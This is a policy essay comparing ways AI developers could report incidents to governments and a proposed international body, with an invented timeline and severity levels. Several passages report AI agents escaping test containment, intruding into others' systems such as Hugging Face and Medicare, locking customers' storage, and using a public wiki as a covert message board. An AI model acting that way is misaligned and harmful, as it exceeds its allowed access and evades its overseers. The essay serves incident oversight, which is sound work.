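Since 1992, captains of ships under attack have been able to report directly, at any hour, to the International Maritime Bureau's Piracy Reporting Centre in Kuala Lumpur. Its staff alert the authorities of the nearest coastal state and warn other ships, without first asking the country whose flag the attacked ship flies. The centre belongs to a business organisation and cannot order a navy to act. Some captains still don't report attacks because an investigation could delay their ship.

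Distress beacons work more like a joint report. When a ship's beacon goes off, the satellite network Cospas-Sarsat alerts both the rescue service responsible for that stretch of sea and the country where the owner registered the beacon. Neither can stop the other from receiving the alert. Canada, France, the United States and the Soviet Union set up the network during the Cold War, so automatic sharing does not require friendly relations. It is harder for an AI developer, because its report, unlike a distress signal, could amount to admitting that it broke into someone's computers.

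### The scientists' registry

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body on AI containment. The body would set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Developers would first test their most advanced models on machines with no connection to outside networks. Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, writes that the body would receive reports of every security incident in which containment failed, and that these reports would eventually become public.

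The third winner of that Turing Award, Yann LeCun, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not an existential threat. The signatories partly agree, describing some of the cases as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" in a passage quoted by *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. The case for a registry doesn't depend on who is right, because a record of badly built test environments would be useful even to someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology.

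Publishing every incident would help other developers learn, but only if companies kept reporting. They would be more likely to do so if publication were delayed and the registry were separate from any body that could punish them. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and also take incident reports. A developer would then have to report its incidents to the same board that decides whether it can release its next model. American aviation regulators had NASA collect pilots' confidential reports to avoid this problem.

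Treaties bind the states that join them, so any duty on companies to report to a new international body would have to come from national laws. Developers already report directly to the EU AI Office under a law that covers 27 countries, which shows that direct reporting can be required. But the Office judged OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack insufficient, so the law did not guarantee a good report. The UN General Assembly is due to hold an informal meeting on AI on 15 December, ahead of a global dialogue in May 2027. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, it is unsettled who would have the power to enforce any rules.

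Wong does not want to start with what he called "an elaborate new international architecture". The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that 22 countries and the European Commission took part in the October meeting where he suggested his pilot. Even a few of them could appoint duty officers and test whether calls are answered.

### How the routes compare

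| | Home-government route | Direct route | Joint report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, unless officials approve the wording in advance | Fast, unless the body must wait for a government | Almost as fast as the direct route |
| Legal authority | Strong where national law requires reports | Weak without national laws behind it | Needs a national law that allows or requires the second copy |
| Trust | Other states may doubt a rival government's version | Companies must trust a new, multinational staff | Two recipients can compare what they received |
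| Confidentiality | Fewest people see the first report | Depends on the body's secrecy rules | More copies, so more chances of a leak |
| Verification | Officials may be able to demand logs | The body can only ask the company and the victims | Both kinds of check can start at once |
| Risk that a government suppresses the alert | High | Low | Low |

Direct reporting best protects reports from suppression, but governments are unlikely to accept it as the only route. Even in the EU, whose members have given a shared body more power than any other group of states has, governments recently resisted a similar plan. The Commission had proposed a single European portal for companies' incident reports. On 21 October the Council, which represents the member governments, agreed to seek a national entry point in each country instead, with an EU-level information point and measures to coordinate cross-border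 notifications, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). If France and Germany want to receive reports themselves, the United States and China will hardly agree to let an international body receive them first, though they might agree to let it receive them as well.

A joint report also depends on the home government's permission. An American company could send a short factual alert abroad without breaking export law, but officials who asked developers to keep new models from British testers could also ask them to hold back alerts. A Chinese company would probably need advance approval if the body counted as a foreign law-enforcement agency. China might therefore insist that its companies report through the government, and the body would then have to accept both direct reports and reports sent through governments.

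### The four-country example

The Larkspur example can put rough numbers on this. The agent starts locking customers' storage at hour 0. Suppose Larkspur's engineers find the agent behind it at hour 12 and take an hour to write an alert. I have invented the other delays:

- Home-government officials need 2 hours to check the alert with Larkspur, and then 12 hours to agree on what may go abroad.
- The body needs 1 hour to process an alert from a government and 3 hours to check one that comes from a company.
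- After a joint report, the home government has 4 hours to correct the alert or add to it before the body sends it on.
- The slowest of the four affected governments takes 2 hours to read its messages.

| Step | Home-government route | Direct route | Joint report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur sends the alert | Hour 13 | Hour 13 | Hour 13 |
| Home government finishes with it | Hour 27 | Not needed | Hour 17 |
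| Body sends it on | Hour 28 | Hour 16 | Hour 17 |
| Last affected government reads it | Hour 30 | Hour 18 | Hour 19 |

All four governments would already have received ordinary incident reports by hour 16, but each would know only its own part. From the alert, all four would learn that one AI agent was responsible and that Larkspur could stop it. Officials in New Delhi would have had a report blaming an intruder since hour 7. If the alert came through the home government, they could spend up to 23 hours looking for a hacker, compared with 12 with a joint report.

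Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the order:

| Hour at which the last affected government learns | Home-government route | Direct route | Joint report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays as above | 30 | 18 | 19 |
| Officials have approved the wording in advance and need 1 hour, not 12 | 19 | 18 | 19 |
| Home government holds the alert for 3 days | 90 | 18 | 19 |
| Body must wait for the home government to confirm, which takes 24 hours | 30 | 42 | 39 |

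The number of offices a report passes through matters less than how long officials take to decide. Reporting through a home government that had approved a standard alert beforehand would be as quick as a joint report. Reporting directly to the international body becomes the slowest route if the body has to wait for the home government to confirm the report, as a cautious reading of the WHO's rule would require. In this invented case, a body that copied Article 9 without a time limit would lose most of the benefit of hearing from companies.

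If China did not join the body, reports might not reach it by any of the three routes. Washington would then have to use its own incident line to Beijing, which is a good reason to keep the home government informed whichever route companies use.

These differences are also small compared with the delays inside companies. OpenAI waited 29 days before reporting the Medicare intrusion, and it would have waited just as long on any route, because the route matters only after a company has decided to send a warning.

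### Making the home-government route safer

The simplest improvement is to set a deadline for officials as well as companies. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that the agency coordinate emergency containment where appropriate. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the safety case the developer wrote before releasing a system. For example, if OpenAI had claimed in a safety case that agents in its hacking tests could not reach the internet, its staff would have had to report an incident in late May, without first deciding whether it was serious. The proposal covers systems before public deployment, so governments would have to extend it to models that a developer never plans to release.

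The agency would then have its own four hours to send a standard alert abroad. A named senior official could stop the alert only in writing, and the objection would lapse after a day unless someone renewed it.

The company could also send the international body a receipt containing only a case number and the time it alerted its government. If no alert with that number arrived from the government within 12 hours, the body would ask the government why. A government could then no longer suppress an alert without the body knowing that one existed. The receipt would reveal nothing about the company's systems, so it should be easy to clear with lawyers.

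### Making the direct route trustworthy

The international body would need to verify who was calling. Each developer and large cloud provider could register a contact point, and a duty officer would call back on the registered number before treating a message as genuine. Any government could register its own office in the same way.

Some companies would report only if the body withheld their names. In an *anonymised relay*, the body removes identifying details, as the sector sharing centers do, and passes recipients' questions back to the company under a case number. This works well for near misses, where other developers mainly need to know what went wrong. But there are so few frontier developers that a description of an unreleased model in a large hacking test would narrow the possible sources to two or three companies.

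Anonymity works much less well in emergencies, because the recipients need to know whom to ask to switch the agent off. The company should therefore lose its anonymity once an agent is doing harm that the company has not stopped, and it should know this when it registers.

### Severity levels

A joint report needs a shared rule for how far and how fast the alert travels. Three levels might be enough:

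| Level | Test | Who receives it | Company named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | The agent broke its operator's rules but touched nobody else's systems | Home government and the body; other countries get a monthly summary | No |
| 2. Warning | The agent entered or misused someone else's systems, and the company has stopped it | Governments of the countries concerned, within 24 hours | Yes, to those governments |
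| 3. Emergency | The agent is still acting outside its operator's control on someone else's systems, or threatens lives or essential services | Every contact point, by telephone, after the home government's four hours | Yes |

The Medicare intrusion would have been a level 2 warning in August. The Hugging Face attack would have been level 3 while it was going on, if OpenAI had recognised it. The levels would also cover events that don't fit existing categories, such as OpenAI's agents using a German-language wiki as a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki case fits neither the security breaches nor the serious harms in the EU's code of practice, and cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks. The wiki case would be level 2 under the table's test, because the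 agents misused somebody else's website.

Companies will sometimes choose the wrong severity level, so the rules should let them change it. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4 on the seven-level international scale for nuclear events. It raised the rating to 5 six days later and to 7, the maximum, a month after the accident. If Japan had waited for the right rating before telling anyone, neighbouring countries would have been badly served.

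If a company can't tell which level applies, it should choose the higher one. The home government could add facts or ask the international body to remove a specific detail, such as the name of a program with an unpatched flaw, but it could not lower the level or block the alert.

### False alarms

Choosing the higher level will produce false alarms. Cospas-Sarsat gets many because people set off beacons by accident. Rescue staff often start by calling the number the owner registered, which can reveal a false alarm within minutes. The call back to the company would identify false alarms about AI in the same way, and it would also catch impostors.

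Recipients have to decide what to do before anyone is certain that an alert is real. Suppose an alert asks 300 water utilities to run their pumps by hand for a day, at a cost of $20,000 each, or $6 million in total. If a real attack would cost $300 million, the precaution is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 2 per cent (6 ÷ 300). Shutting off the water for a day, at a cost of $150 million, would be worthwhile only if that chance exceeded 50 per cent. An alert should therefore list cheap steps to take now and expensive ones to take only after confirmation.

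When an alert turns out to be wrong, the company should send a withdrawal under the same case number, and the body should make sure the withdrawal reaches everyone who received the original. The body could also publish how many alerts companies withdraw each year, without naming the senders. If companies never withdrew any, they would probably be waiting too long to report.
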